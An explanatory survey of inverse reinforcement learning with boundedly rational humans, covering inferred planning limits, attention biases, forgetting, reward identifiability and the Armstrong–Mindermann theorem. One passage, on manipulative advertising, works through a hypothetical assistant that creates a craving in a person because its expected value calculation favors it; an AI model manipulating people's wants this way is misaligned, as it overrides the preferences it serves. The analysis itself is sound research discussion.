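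Three quarters of the way through a path, the short-plan method ranked the true gem first 74% of the time. The standard method did so only 33% of the time, no better than guessing, because its calculations had not converged. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the standard method the recorded paths in advance, so that it could concentrate on the positions that mattered, it reached 80%. After a quarter of the path, the short-plan method was more accurate, at 74% against 44%. It also had an early lead in two of the three other tasks. So its main advantages were speed and, usually, more accurate early inferences.

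These tests used simulated players, many of whom planned as the model assumed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recorded five real players, and the method ranked their true goals first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% in a word-building task. The main results don't include a figure for noisy rationality on the same games. In all these tests, the observer inferred only the goal and assumed the planner's settings.

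Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, added slips of action and confused goals, such as spelling "pear" as "paer". They asked people to guess the goals of simulated players. In one game, the player wasted a key on the first door to the red gem. People immediately recognized that the player wanted that gem, while the noisy-rationality model's guesses shifted toward the yellow one. Across all the gem games, the guesses of 18 people correlated at 0.87 with those of the paper's model. As in the donut-shop experiments, this agreement doesn't show that people judge correctly.

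### Inferring how long a person thinks

Jacob and colleagues infer the amount of planning instead of assuming it. They treat each person, or each group of similar people, as having a range of thinking budgets b, and average over them:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_b p_i(b)\, \pi_b(a \mid s, R)$$

Here $p_i(b)$ is how often group i uses budget b, and $\pi_b$ is the policy of someone who wants R and stops thinking after b steps. Running a separate search for every budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use search methods that produce a usable answer after every step. A single run up to the largest budget then also gives the policy for every smaller one.

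Jacob and colleagues first tested their method on five simulated walkers in a maze with five exits. The walkers looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method inferred these limits almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the walkers' next moves. Noisy rationality predicted 20%, but this is a weak baseline because guessing one of four directions at random would predict about 25%. Jacob and colleagues attribute their method's remaining errors to the rewards it inferred for the exits, so the test is stronger evidence that the method can infer planning limits than that it can infer goals.

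Their other two tests used human data. In a communication game, a speaker sees three color patches and describes one of them to a listener. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is also purple, which requires thinking about how the listener will take the word. The budget is the number of rounds of such reasoning. In chess, it is the number of positions that the player searches. The table gives the percentage of intended colors or chess moves that each model predicted correctly:

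| Task | Fitted thinking budget | Fitted alternative | No such reasoning or search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors, players grouped by skill | 84.0 | 83.9 | 83.3 |
| Colors, rounds grouped by difficulty | 82.7 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | 44.2 | 43.8 | 42.1 |

The alternative to fitting a budget is noisy rationality for colors and, for chess, a fixed-length search with an adjustable balance between exploring new moves and pursuing promising ones. The gains from fitting a budget are tiny, and in one row it did worse than both alternatives.

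In chess, the inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. The link with time is the best evidence that the budgets measure thinking, because more time allows more thought. The link with rating is harder to interpret. Strong players may simply judge positions better, and because the model used the same judgment of positions for everyone, better judgment would appear as longer search. The observer inferred only the budget in chess, where the goal of winning was given, but inferred both the budget and the speaker's intended color in the color game.

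### Driving with part of the road in mind

Ho and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people plan with a simplified picture of a situation, which includes only the details that are worth the attention. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, turned this idea into a method for inferring what a driver tends to overlook. They define the value of having a set of objects C in mind as

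$$V(s, \pi_C) - \lvert C \rvert$$

where $\pi_C$ is the best policy for a road that contains only the objects in C, V is how well this policy does on the real road, and |C| is the number of objects. Drivers also have habits of attention, so each object of a given kind adds a bias λ to the total. Someone who learned to drive in southern California might have a negative λ for ice. The probability that the driver plans with a particular set grows exponentially with the total.

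In their simplest driving task, reaching the destination earns 100, hitting a traffic cone costs 10, and hitting a parked car costs 100 and ends the trip. On ice, the car slips sideways 40% of the time. Suppose that steering around a patch of ice costs 2. A driver who doesn't notice the ice loses 4 on average if it lies between two cones. Between two parked cars the average loss is 80, because a crash costs 100 and also forfeits the 100 for arriving. After subtracting the 2 for steering and the 1 for attention, noticing the ice is worth 1 in the first case and 77 in the second. The bias is then added:

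| λ for ice | Ice between cones | Ice between parked cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 77 |
| −10 | −9 | 67 |
| −100 | −99 | −23 |

A driver with a moderate bias crosses the ice between the cones but avoids the ice between the cars, and a driver with a strong bias crosses both. These oversights depend on both the danger and the driver's habits, a pattern that random noise would not produce.

Banerjee and colleagues tested how well a method that assumes the driver sees everything could explain such a driver's behavior. They simulated 100 trips with λ = −10, in which the driver crossed two icy patches between cones about equally often. The method could attribute the crossings only to a taste for driving on ice, noise or impatience. Even with all three adjusted to fit, it predicted a driver who mostly crossed just one of the patches and sometimes never arrived.

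With 1,000 simulated drivers, the attention model recovered the biases for ice and cones well, but not the bias for parked cars. Overlooking a parked car carries such a large penalty that the tested biases, from −50 to 50, were often too small to affect behavior, and drivers with quite different biases acted alike.

The largest test used ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains recordings of real roads. A neural network drove one car, planning as if only one other vehicle existed, while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. The method recovered three biases in which vehicles the driver attended to, based on the vehicles' direction of travel and risk of collision, from 80 trips per simulated driver, or about 12 minutes of driving. Nobody has shown that it works on human drivers. It infers only the driver's limit, taking the reward function as known,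 and it assumes that the driver keeps the same objects in mind for the whole trip.

### Forgetting what one has seen

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who plans well but forgets. The person starts in the corridor of a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm of the T has the reward. At every step, the person forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ, then acts as well as possible on what they still remember.

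A person who knows how forgetful they are will plan around it. When the chance of forgetting at each step is θ = 0.4, they have a 22% chance of remembering a single sighting after three steps (0.6³), but a 52% chance of remembering at least one of three sightings. The simulated person therefore stayed in the room to look again. At θ = 0.7, they went back to check after forgetting. At θ = 1, looking was pointless, so they picked an arm at random without visiting the room. To an observer who doesn't account for forgetting, the person at θ = 0.4 seems to like the room, and the person at θ = 1 seems to know where they are going.

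The observer tries several values of θ and, for each one, simulates many versions of what the person might currently remember. It gives more weight to a value if the simulated memories make the person's next action likely. The average error in θ fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. After 100 steps, which covered several runs through the maze, it was below 0.01.

That accuracy is partly due to the setup, in which the observer knew the reward, the layout and the form of forgetting, and θ could take only 11 values. Even so, in one example the observer needed some time to tell a θ of 0.4 from 0.6, because both lead to similar behavior. The people were all simulated, and the method infers their limits and what they currently remember, but not their goals.

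Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant to use these estimates. It mostly left people alone if they had good memories, and reminded moderately forgetful people of what they had seen. When θ was 0.9 or more, it told people which way to go, because they would forget a reminder at once. An assistant that modeled people as noisily rational could learn that someone often made mistakes, but not whether a reminder would help.

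### Foresight that changes with the situation

People may look further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, allow for this, and they infer both the reward function and the limit from human behavior. They used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The method works in three stages:

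1. Guess a reward function and train several policies on it, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps. For the street these were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps, and for the highway 12 to 24 steps, or about 2 to 5 seconds.
2. Adjust the reward function until a classifier that uses it can no longer easily tell the policies' actions from people's. Retrain the policies after each adjustment.
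3. Keep the reward function and policies fixed, and fit a rule p(h | s) for how much weight the policy with foresight h gets in situation s.

The predicted behavior is the weighted mixture of the policies. It has the same form as the formula of Jacob and colleagues, but the weights now depend on the situation. The table shows how often each model's most likely action was the one the person took, in episodes that Kim and colleagues had kept out of the fitting:

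| Model | Street | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with unlimited foresight | 55% | 63% |
| One fixed depth of foresight | 61% | 65% |
| Depth that varies between episodes | 62% | 68% |
| Depth that varies with the situation | 65% | 72% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 69% | 79% |

Each step toward more flexible foresight improved the predictions. The standard model underestimated how often people stand still on the street by 15.5 percentage points, and the new model reduced this gap to 4.9 points. Direct imitation predicted individual actions best, as expected, since it is trained only to do that, but it doesn't infer what people want.

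It is less clear that the richer model improved the inferred rewards. Its rewards correlated with the standard model's at about 0.75 on the street and 0.86 on the highway. When Kim and colleagues retrained the same model, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.88. Changing the model of foresight therefore changed the rewards only slightly more than retraining did on the street, and no more than retraining did on the highway. Since nobody knows the participants' true rewards, the small change could also have made the inferred rewards less accurate.

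The inferred depth is also an indirect measure of foresight. Every policy uses a learned estimate of what happens beyond its last step, so even the shortest takes some account of the distant future. Kim and colleagues compared the depths with questionnaires and found that more anxious people varied their foresight less on the street. The correlation was only −0.30 and was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for task scores. On the highway, the measured change in foresight near other vehicles varied a lot between training runs.

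### Can a cost of thinking explain anything?

If an observer can assume that thinking takes any amount of effort, they can explain any choice, whatever the person wants. When someone takes the longer road, the observer can say that finding the shorter one would have taken too much effort. Someone who hates donuts could likewise be modeled as loving them but finding donut shops hard to notice. Lieder and Griffiths themselves start from the problem that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given observation.

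An explanation based on the cost of attention can be tested if that cost is assumed to stay the same across tasks. Suppose someone checks a bill when a mistake would cost them $1, but doesn't check an equally long bill when an equally likely mistake would cost $10. If they want to save money, no fixed cost of checking can explain both choices. Rawat and Rust describe a more general test by Hoiles and colleagues. It determines whether any reward function, combined with a cost of attention, could account for a whole set of choices, and if so recovers the reward function and the cost.

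Passing such a test still doesn't distinguish a preference from an oversight. Suppose a person walks home through a park although a shortcut would save 2 minutes. They may enjoy the park, or finding the shortcut may take more thought than 2 minutes are worth. Making the task easier would show which explanation is right. Like the sign about the queue at café B, a sign to the shortcut would change the behavior only of a person who had overlooked it. Increasing the time saved to 10 minutes wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because both kinds of person might then switch.

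Harder tasks can also reveal how far ahead a person plans. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to test whether an observer could infer if a planner looked one, two or three steps ahead. The planner accepted a penalty to uncover rewards in a branching tree, then chose a path. The observer was right a third of the time in a tree with two levels, which is no better than chance, but 60% of the time with three levels and 72% with six. The observer knew what the rewards were worth to the planner, so its accuracy would probably be lower if it had to infer the planner's goal too.

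This works only if the observer decides in advance how the cost depends on the task, for example one unit per object. The more freely the limit can change between situations, as in the model of Kim and colleagues, the more easily the observer can mistake a preference for a limit. Testing on new episodes guards against fitting noise but would not expose this mistake, because a wrong reward function paired with a wrong limit can predict the same actions as the right pair.

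## Finding out what behavior cannot settle, and what data would

More data corrects some mistakes about what a person wants but not others. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would rule out every other reward function. Usually several remain, and the differences between them matter only if they would lead an assistant to act differently.

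Several reward functions can fit even unlimited data, for different reasons. Some rank every policy in an environment in the same order, so choosing the wrong one does no harm there. Others rank policies differently but predict the same behavior in the one environment where the observer has watched the person. And if the observer doesn't know the person's limits, different wants combined with different limits can produce the same behavior in every environment.

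### Rewards that rank every policy the same way

Doubling all rewards doesn't change how the policies rank. An observer who doesn't know β cannot tell doubled rewards from a doubled β, as in the example of the person who picked A 80% of the time.

Another change with no effect on the ranking is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Give every state s any number h(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

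$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s)$$

Suppose γ is 0.9, a kiosk has a potential of 10, and every other place has a potential of 0. Arriving at the kiosk now earns a bonus of 9, and leaving it carries a penalty of 10. If the commuter leaves one step after arriving, the penalty has a present value of 9 on arrival, which cancels the bonus. A commuter who lingers loses 1 for each extra step, but the present value of all the penalties is still 9. An observer could therefore conclude that the commuter loves reaching the kiosk and hates leaving it, when the commuter doesn't care about it at all.

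Rewards that depend on where an action happens to lead allow one more change. Suppose a bus is on time half the time. One person values arriving on time at 10 and arriving late at 0. Another values both at 5. For both, taking the bus is worth 5 on average. Moving reward between the possible next states in this way, called redistribution, changes no policy's expected total as long as

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, R'(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, R(s,a,s')$$

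In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) let rewards depend on the next state for this reason. They point out that Ng and Russell missed the resulting structure in their analysis, as did Cao and colleagues.

If the bus company improves its service so that 90% of buses are on time, the bus becomes worth 9 to the first person and stays at 5 for the second. If cycling is worth 7 to both, only the first should now take the bus, so the two reward functions no longer predict the same choice.

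### Rewards that one environment cannot tell apart

Potential shaping can cause the same problem. Many methods attach each reward to a state and an action, regardless of where the action leads. The bonus of 9 is then attached to turning left at a certain corner, because that turn leads to the kiosk. If roadworks send the left turn straight to a park, the modeled commuter still receives the 9 for turning left but never incurs the penalty of 10 for leaving the kiosk. The observer will wrongly predict that the commuter strongly likes turning left.

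Rawat and Rust give an extreme example. Under maximum causal entropy with an entropy weight of 1, the formula

$$\hat{R}(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

always yields a reward function that fits the observed policy π perfectly. For the person who picks A 80% of the time, A gets −0.22 and B gets −1.61. This is just the policy rewritten as a reward function. It equals the true rewards after potential shaping, so it mixes the value of each action with the value of everything that usually follows, and it fails when something else follows.

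Watching the person in a second environment can help a lot. Cao and colleagues proved that, under maximum causal entropy, two environments with sufficiently different transitions determine the rewards up to a constant. In the example, the observer would watch the commuter before and after the roadworks, since only someone who likes left turns would keep turning left without another reason. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour that, with limited data, how large the error in the rewards can be depends on how different the transitions are.

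Economists often cannot move people to a second environment, so they fix some rewards by assumption. In a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 unknown rewards, but the policy provides only 20 independent numbers, because the third probability in each state follows from the other two. If the observer knows the reward for one action in each state, the policy determines the remaining 20. In a 2026 study of people reading serialized fiction, Lee and colleagues did this by assuming that quitting the series was worth zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong even though the model fits perfectly.

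Sometimes the remaining ambiguity doesn't affect the question at hand. According to Rawat and Rust, certain predictions about a changed environment are the same for every reward function that fits the data. An observer who only needs such a prediction doesn't have to identify the true reward function.

### Any reward fits any behavior

So far the observer has known how the person turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what the observer can infer about the person's wants without this knowledge. Their observer knows the environment and exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person would teach it nothing more.

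Take a person who always picks A over B. Suppose they prefer either A or B, and choose in one of four ways:

| How the person chooses | Choice if they prefer A | Choice if they prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better option | A | B |
| Picks the worse option | B | A |
| Always picks A | A | A |
| Always picks B | B | B |

Four of the eight combinations lead to A, two for each preference. An observer who considers all eight equally likely at the start learns nothing about the preference from seeing A.

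The general theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some behavioral model turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is that one such model ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy, like "always picks A" in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. An observer using Bayes' rule cannot calculate how likely the behavior is under a reward function without first assigning a probability to each behavioral model.

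They describe three combinations that fit any policy and are useless to anyone who wants to help:

| How the person chooses | What they want | What an assistant would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as observed, whatever the rewards | Every reward is 0 | Nothing it does matters |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action they actually take, 0 for all others | The person needs no help |
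| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action they actually take, 0 for all others | It should stop the person from doing whatever they are about to do |

An assistant might try to play safe by choosing a policy that does reasonably well under every possible reward function. A theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 limits how well this can work. Regret is again the reward lost, here by a policy π compared with the best one. Starting from any state, every π satisfies

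$$\max_{R} \text{Regret}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} \max_{\pi',\,R} \text{Regret}(\pi', R)$$

Whatever the assistant does, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could ever lose. Suppose the assistant has to fetch A or B, and rewards range from −1 to 1, so fetching the wrong one can lose 2. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average in the worst case, which is half of that, and no other strategy can lower this worst-case loss.

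### Why simplicity does not rescue the inference

Scientists face this problem all the time, since many theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. Their argument has three steps:

1. Applying a behavioral model to a reward function gives the policy, and this takes very little code. No combination that fits can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
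2. Each of the three useless combinations takes only a little code to build from the policy.
3. The useless combinations are therefore all about as short as the shortest combination that fits.

This leaves open whether a sensible description of the person, with realistic wants and realistic mistakes, is longer. If the sensible description were the shortest way to write down the policy, the useless ones could be about as short, but no shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible description is longer, but they don't prove it. They point to an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. The policy already contains what people would pay, but a sensible description must also contain how much of that was a mistake, and people disagree about such judgments. Explanations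 of the same behavior differ between cultures, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. This makes it plausible that a sensible description needs extra information, but no one knows how much.

The conjecture plays no part in their other result, which concerns the reversed reward function. For any behavioral model M, define the reversed model −M by

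$$(-M)(R) = M(-R)$$

Applying −M to −R gives M(R), the original policy. So if a sensible description fits, another fits equally well, in which the person wants the exact opposite and goes about it in exactly the wrong way. This second description needs only two extra minus signs. In the two-option case, it describes the person who prefers B and always picks the worse option.

Movement scientists already work with reversed signs when they describe a person as minimizing a cost. They know from what they take "cost" to mean, not from the movements, that people don't want high costs.

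The two minus signs may not be enough to rule out the reversed description. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a description's probability, so ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times less likely. But in a programming language where minimizing is the basic operation, the sensible description could be the one that needs extra bits. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that count running time, and measures that limit the complexity of only the reward function or only the behavioral model. None of these excludes all the useless descriptions.

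### Knowing everything a person would do

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a similar difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The essay examines a popular plan in which an AI system observes what users say and do, infers what they prefer, and then tries to make the world better according to those preferences. In the "easy" version of the problem, Christiano assumes unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behavior. Even then, the system has to find a policy better than the one it is learning from.

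An observer who can predict a chess novice's every move can match the novice's play, but to play better on the novice's behalf, the observer has to know which moves were mistakes. In chess this is easy because everybody knows the goal is to win. When the goal is unknown, the observer needs an account of the person's mistakes. Better predictions don't supply one, because a model can predict a mistake accurately by treating it as something the person wanted. Christiano doesn't claim that finding such an account is impossible, and recommends more theoretical research on it.

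The problem gets worse if an assistant can influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of manipulative advertising. Someone who buys a product after seeing an advertisement may really want it, or the advertisement may have overridden what they want. The purchase fits both explanations. Suppose leaving a person alone is worth 10 to them. The assistant could instead make them crave something easy to supply. That outcome would be worth 9.5 judged by their original wants, but 100 if the craving counted as what they want. An assistant that assigns a probability of only 1% to the craving counting expects a value of 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.4, so it prefers to create the craving.

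### How far the replies go

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as acting rationally. Observation cannot supply these assumptions, but they can be quite weak. In the two-option table, suppose the observer thinks there is a 70% chance that the person picks the better option, and a 10% chance of each of the other three ways of choosing. Seeing the person pick A then raises the probability that they prefer A from 50% to 80%.

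The observer now has a usable answer, but a thousand more choices of A would leave the probability at 80%, since all four ways of choosing are perfectly consistent. The remaining 20% and which option the answer favors both come entirely from the assumptions. An observer who gave 70% to "picks the worse option" would conclude from the same data that the person probably prefers B.

An AI system could try to use the assumptions people make when they judge what others want and when others are making a mistake. These judgments often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Using these assumptions would rule out absurd answers, such as that a person hates everything they do. It would work less well in disputed cases, such as the donut-shop experiment, where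 people were almost evenly split over what the diner preferred. Most people might also agree on a wrong answer, for example that someone who gave up a well-paid job made a mistake, when that person is glad to have left.

Researchers most often respond by restricting the family of behavioral models, as all the methods in the previous sections do. If every model in the family makes better actions more likely, the family excludes "always picks A" and "picks the worse option", and the one-line proof fails. This can work very well, as when the sign about the queue let the observer tell a taste for café A from a false belief about café B. But the observer has to choose the family, and that choice is a normative assumption. The observer can learn from data that no model in the family fits, but not that a model that fits is the right one.

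Even the correct behavioral model may not be enough to infer what people want. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied people whose preferences can reverse over time, like the person who set out for a meal and took a treat. They proved that these people's behavior generally doesn't contain enough information about their rewards to identify the correct optimal policy.

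The kiosk example shows how this can happen. Suppose the observer knows β and the discounting formula, V/(1 + D), but watches only choices at the kiosk, two steps from the meal. One person values the treat at 6 and the meal at 10, and another values both at 4:

| | Treat minus meal, at the kiosk | Treat minus meal, three steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Treat worth 6, meal worth 10 | 6 − 3.33 = 2.67 | 1.5 − 1.67 = −0.17 |
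| Treat worth 4, meal worth 4 | 4 − 1.33 = 2.67 | 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 |

The two people behave identically at the kiosk, but three steps earlier, one would have planned for the meal and the other for the treat. With a fixed discount factor, preferences never reverse, so an observer could infer the earlier preference from the choices at the kiosk. Because preferences can reverse here, the observer also has to watch a choice made further from the kiosk.

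### Separating beliefs from preferences

Exactly opposite rewards can lead to the same action even if the person chooses sensibly, provided their beliefs also differ. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. Alice may want to win the money and think, from the odds, that she will. Or she may want to lose because she is attracted to Bob and hopes to flatter him, and think from his confidence that he has the better cards.

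Observers could look at how Alice thinks. If she calculates the odds from the cards, she is probably playing for money. But they would have to know what the parts of her thinking mean, which is hard to work out for a computer program and much harder for a brain. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would be more practical. If she calls with the better hand and folds with the worse one, she is probably playing for money, assuming she wants the same thing in both situations and is trying to get it.

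Rawat and Rust describe how economists approach the joint problem. In the example with 10 states and 3 actions, the person's beliefs about where each action leads add 270 unknown numbers to the 30 rewards, while the policy still provides only 20 numbers. Economists usually assume rational expectations, which lets them estimate the beliefs from what really happens. Rawat and Rust point out that machine-learning methods that never model transitions make the same assumption implicitly, because they learn from the transitions that really occurred. Under rational expectations, economists can also infer the discount factor if they place certain restrictions on the rewards. Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that watching experts who plan over different time horizons can reveal both rewards and discount factors.

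As with the tennis players, behavior can reveal beliefs if the observer already knows the rewards. Suppose carrying an umbrella is a nuisance of 4 units, and someone finds it only just worthwhile. They may believe that the chance of rain is 80% and that getting wet would be a nuisance of 5 units, or that the chance is 20% and getting wet would be a nuisance of 20 units. An observer could distinguish these cases by offering them a choice between $10 if it rains and $10 if a coin lands heads. If they want the money, they will bet on rain if they think it is 80% likely and on the coin if they think rain is 20% likely. A series of such bets would reveal how likely they think rain is, and the observer could then infer from their umbrella decision how much they mind getting wet.

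Choices between known rewards can also show how carefully a person chooses. If the person who picks café A 80% of the time also picks the prize worth 1 unit more 73% of the time, then β is about 1, and they must value café A about 1.39 units more than café B. This works only if they choose cafés as carefully as prizes.

However, known rewards don't reveal every belief. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies AI agents that choose optimally according to their own model of the world. The observer sees the agent's rewards, and the agent is right about what its actions do in the environment where it is observed. In one example, the agent chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. It must then treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two models of the world can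 agree on all the original data but favor different treatments for the new patients. With outcomes between 0 and 1, the agent could believe that one treatment is up to 0.8 better or up to 0.4 worse than the other.

Bellot and colleagues also give an exact condition for ruling out a choice in a new situation. Roughly, this is easier if the situation's circumstances were common in the original data. People's beliefs are probably harder to infer than these agents' beliefs, since people can also be wrong about familiar situations.

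Asking people what they want or believe is often the easiest way to get more information. The commuter could say, "I'd go to B if it weren't for the queue." The theorem still applies, because speech is also behavior, and a person could in principle say the opposite of what they want. So the observer has to assume that people usually know their own wants and report them honestly. This seems reasonable for a queue at a café, but less so for someone's deepest values, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, the answers can depend on the order of the questions.

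### Choosing tasks that tell explanations apart

An observer who can set up the situation should choose one where the remaining explanations predict different behavior. Expected information gain measures how much a task will reduce the observer's uncertainty on average:

$$\text{EIG}(\text{task}) = H(\theta) - E\left[H(\theta \mid D, \text{task})\right]$$

Here θ is whatever the observer wants to infer, D is the behavior the task might produce, and H is entropy, the measure of unpredictability from the first section, applied here to the observer's beliefs. If the observer thinks the commuter is equally likely to prefer café A or to have a false belief about the queue at B, the observer's uncertainty is 1 bit. Another ordinary morning would provide no information. The first morning after the sign goes up provides about 0.22 bits on average, because the chance of a visit to B is then 20% under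 the first explanation and 73% under the second.

Dubey and colleagues used this measure to choose among their trees of hidden rewards. They also tried to infer both how far ahead a simulated planner looks and how many uncovered values it can remember. There were six possible combinations, so guessing would be right 17% of the time. Their inferences were no better than guessing with two levels of hidden rewards, but were right 65% of the time with three levels, 80% with four and 88% with five. More levels also meant more work for the planner, and trees with three or four levels gave the most information per click.

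They also report that with the two-level tree, the observer recognized the most limited planner every time, and suggest that small tasks may be good for recognizing simple strategies. This is probably a misreading, because the tree provided almost no information and the observer was right only one time in six overall. One would expect the same results if the observer answered "most limited" for every planner.

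In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) describe an observer that learns an expert's rewards by choosing, from a fixed set of environments, where the expert will give the next demonstration. The observer first tries each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the rewards. It then calculates how much the expert's policy in each environment would change if the estimate were slightly different, and picks the environment where the policy is most sensitive to what is still uncertain about the rewards. Demonstrations in an environment can't reveal a difference in rewards that wouldn't change the expert's policy there.

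In one test, simulated experts walked through mazes with three goals of unknown value. Without the initial round, the observer learned as much from 20 demonstrations when it chose the mazes as it did from 100 when it went through them in turn. It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. These were useful because the expert wandered at random, which showed that no place it could reach was better than any other.

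Another test used randomly generated environments. The table shows the largest loss, multiplied by 100, in 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations:

| Where the expert demonstrated | Environments all about equally different | Some similar, some very different |
|---|---|---|
| The most informative, without an initial round | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Each in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| The same one every time | 18.2 | 24.4 |

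Using several environments helped most when they all differed from one another by about the same amount, while choosing them carefully mattered more when some were nearly redundant.

Villin and colleagues proved that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from rewards that affect behavior in the new environment but in none of the available ones, and more demonstrations cannot reduce it. For example, an observer who can only watch someone at work needs to see them in a different environment to learn what they would do with a day off.

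The guarantees also assume that the expert follows maximum causal entropy with a known amount of randomness. The possible loss grows in proportion to how far the expert falls short of this. Villin and colleagues therefore infer the expert's rewards from known limits, and Dubey and colleagues do the reverse. An observer of real people usually knows neither the rewards nor the limits. The observer could still calculate information gain in the same way, but the result would depend on which combinations of wants and limits they had thought to include.

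## Deciding which limits to assume, which to fit and which to learn

An observer has to decide how much to assume about the person's limits. Fixing all of them makes the inference easier, but any mistake about them then distorts the inferred preferences. If the observer assumes nothing about them, any reward function can fit the behavior. The table lists the main options, from least to most flexible.

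| Behavioral model | Data needed on the person's limits | Computing | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality with a fixed β | None | Solve the task for each candidate reward function | Nothing reveals that β is wrong |
| Noisy rationality with a fitted β | A few dozen choices, ideally with known rewards | Slightly more | β cannot represent a systematic error |
| A named bias with a fitted strength | Choices that the bias would change | Solve the task again for each candidate strength | The person may have a different bias |
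| A model learned from data | Thousands of demonstrations | Train a neural network that plans only approximately | Very different wants can fit equally well |

A reasonable rule of thumb is to start with noisy rationality and fit β on tasks where the person's goal is known. If there are no such tasks, a low guess for β is safer. A named bias is worth adding if there is separate evidence for it and it would change some of the recorded choices. Learning the whole model makes sense only if there is plenty of behavior with known goals.

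### Fitting the rationality parameter

Many researchers set β to 1 for every kind of feedback, although steering a robot along a good route can be much harder than saying which of two routes is better. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) tested whether fitting β separately for each kind helps. Simulated people demonstrated routes across a grid of colored squares, compared pairs of routes, or stopped a robot partway along its route. The observer first gave each person four known reward functions, collected five responses to each, and chose the β that made these 20 responses most likely. It then inferred an unknown reward function from five new responses.

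When the simulated people made many mistakes, the fitted β gave much better results than β = 1 and about the same results as the true value. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a person with β = 1 values A by 2 units more than B. Noisy rationality predicts that they will pick A 88% of the time, and they pick it in nine of ten choices. The observer starts with even odds between this preference and complete indifference. An indifferent person would pick A half the time, so each choice of A can at most double the odds in favor of the preference, however high a β the observer assumes. But a single choice of B can lower those odds by any factor if the assumed β is high enough.

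| Assumed β | Nine choices of A multiply the odds by | One choice of B multiplies the odds by | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.1 | 0.80 | 4 to 1 for the preference |
| 1 (true) | 163 | 0.24 | 39 to 1 for the preference |
| 5 | 512 | 0.00009 | 22 to 1 for indifference |

If the observer assumes a β five times too high, one mistake outweighs nine good choices. Assuming a β five times too low makes the observer less confident, but its conclusion is still right.

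The harm arises because the observer considers only one size of preference. If the observer also considered weaker preferences, a preference of 0.44 units with β = 5 would match the ten choices exactly, and only the scale would be wrong. In practice, the observer's prior or another kind of feedback often limits the scale.

Underestimating β can also do harm if the observer chooses which questions to ask. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative feedback from careful people, but that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations from careless ones. A careless person demonstrating a route can pick from many uninformative routes, while the observer can choose two routes that would be useful to compare. In one simulation, β was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations. An observer that assumed β was 1 for both underestimated how much it could learn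 from comparisons and made worse inferences.

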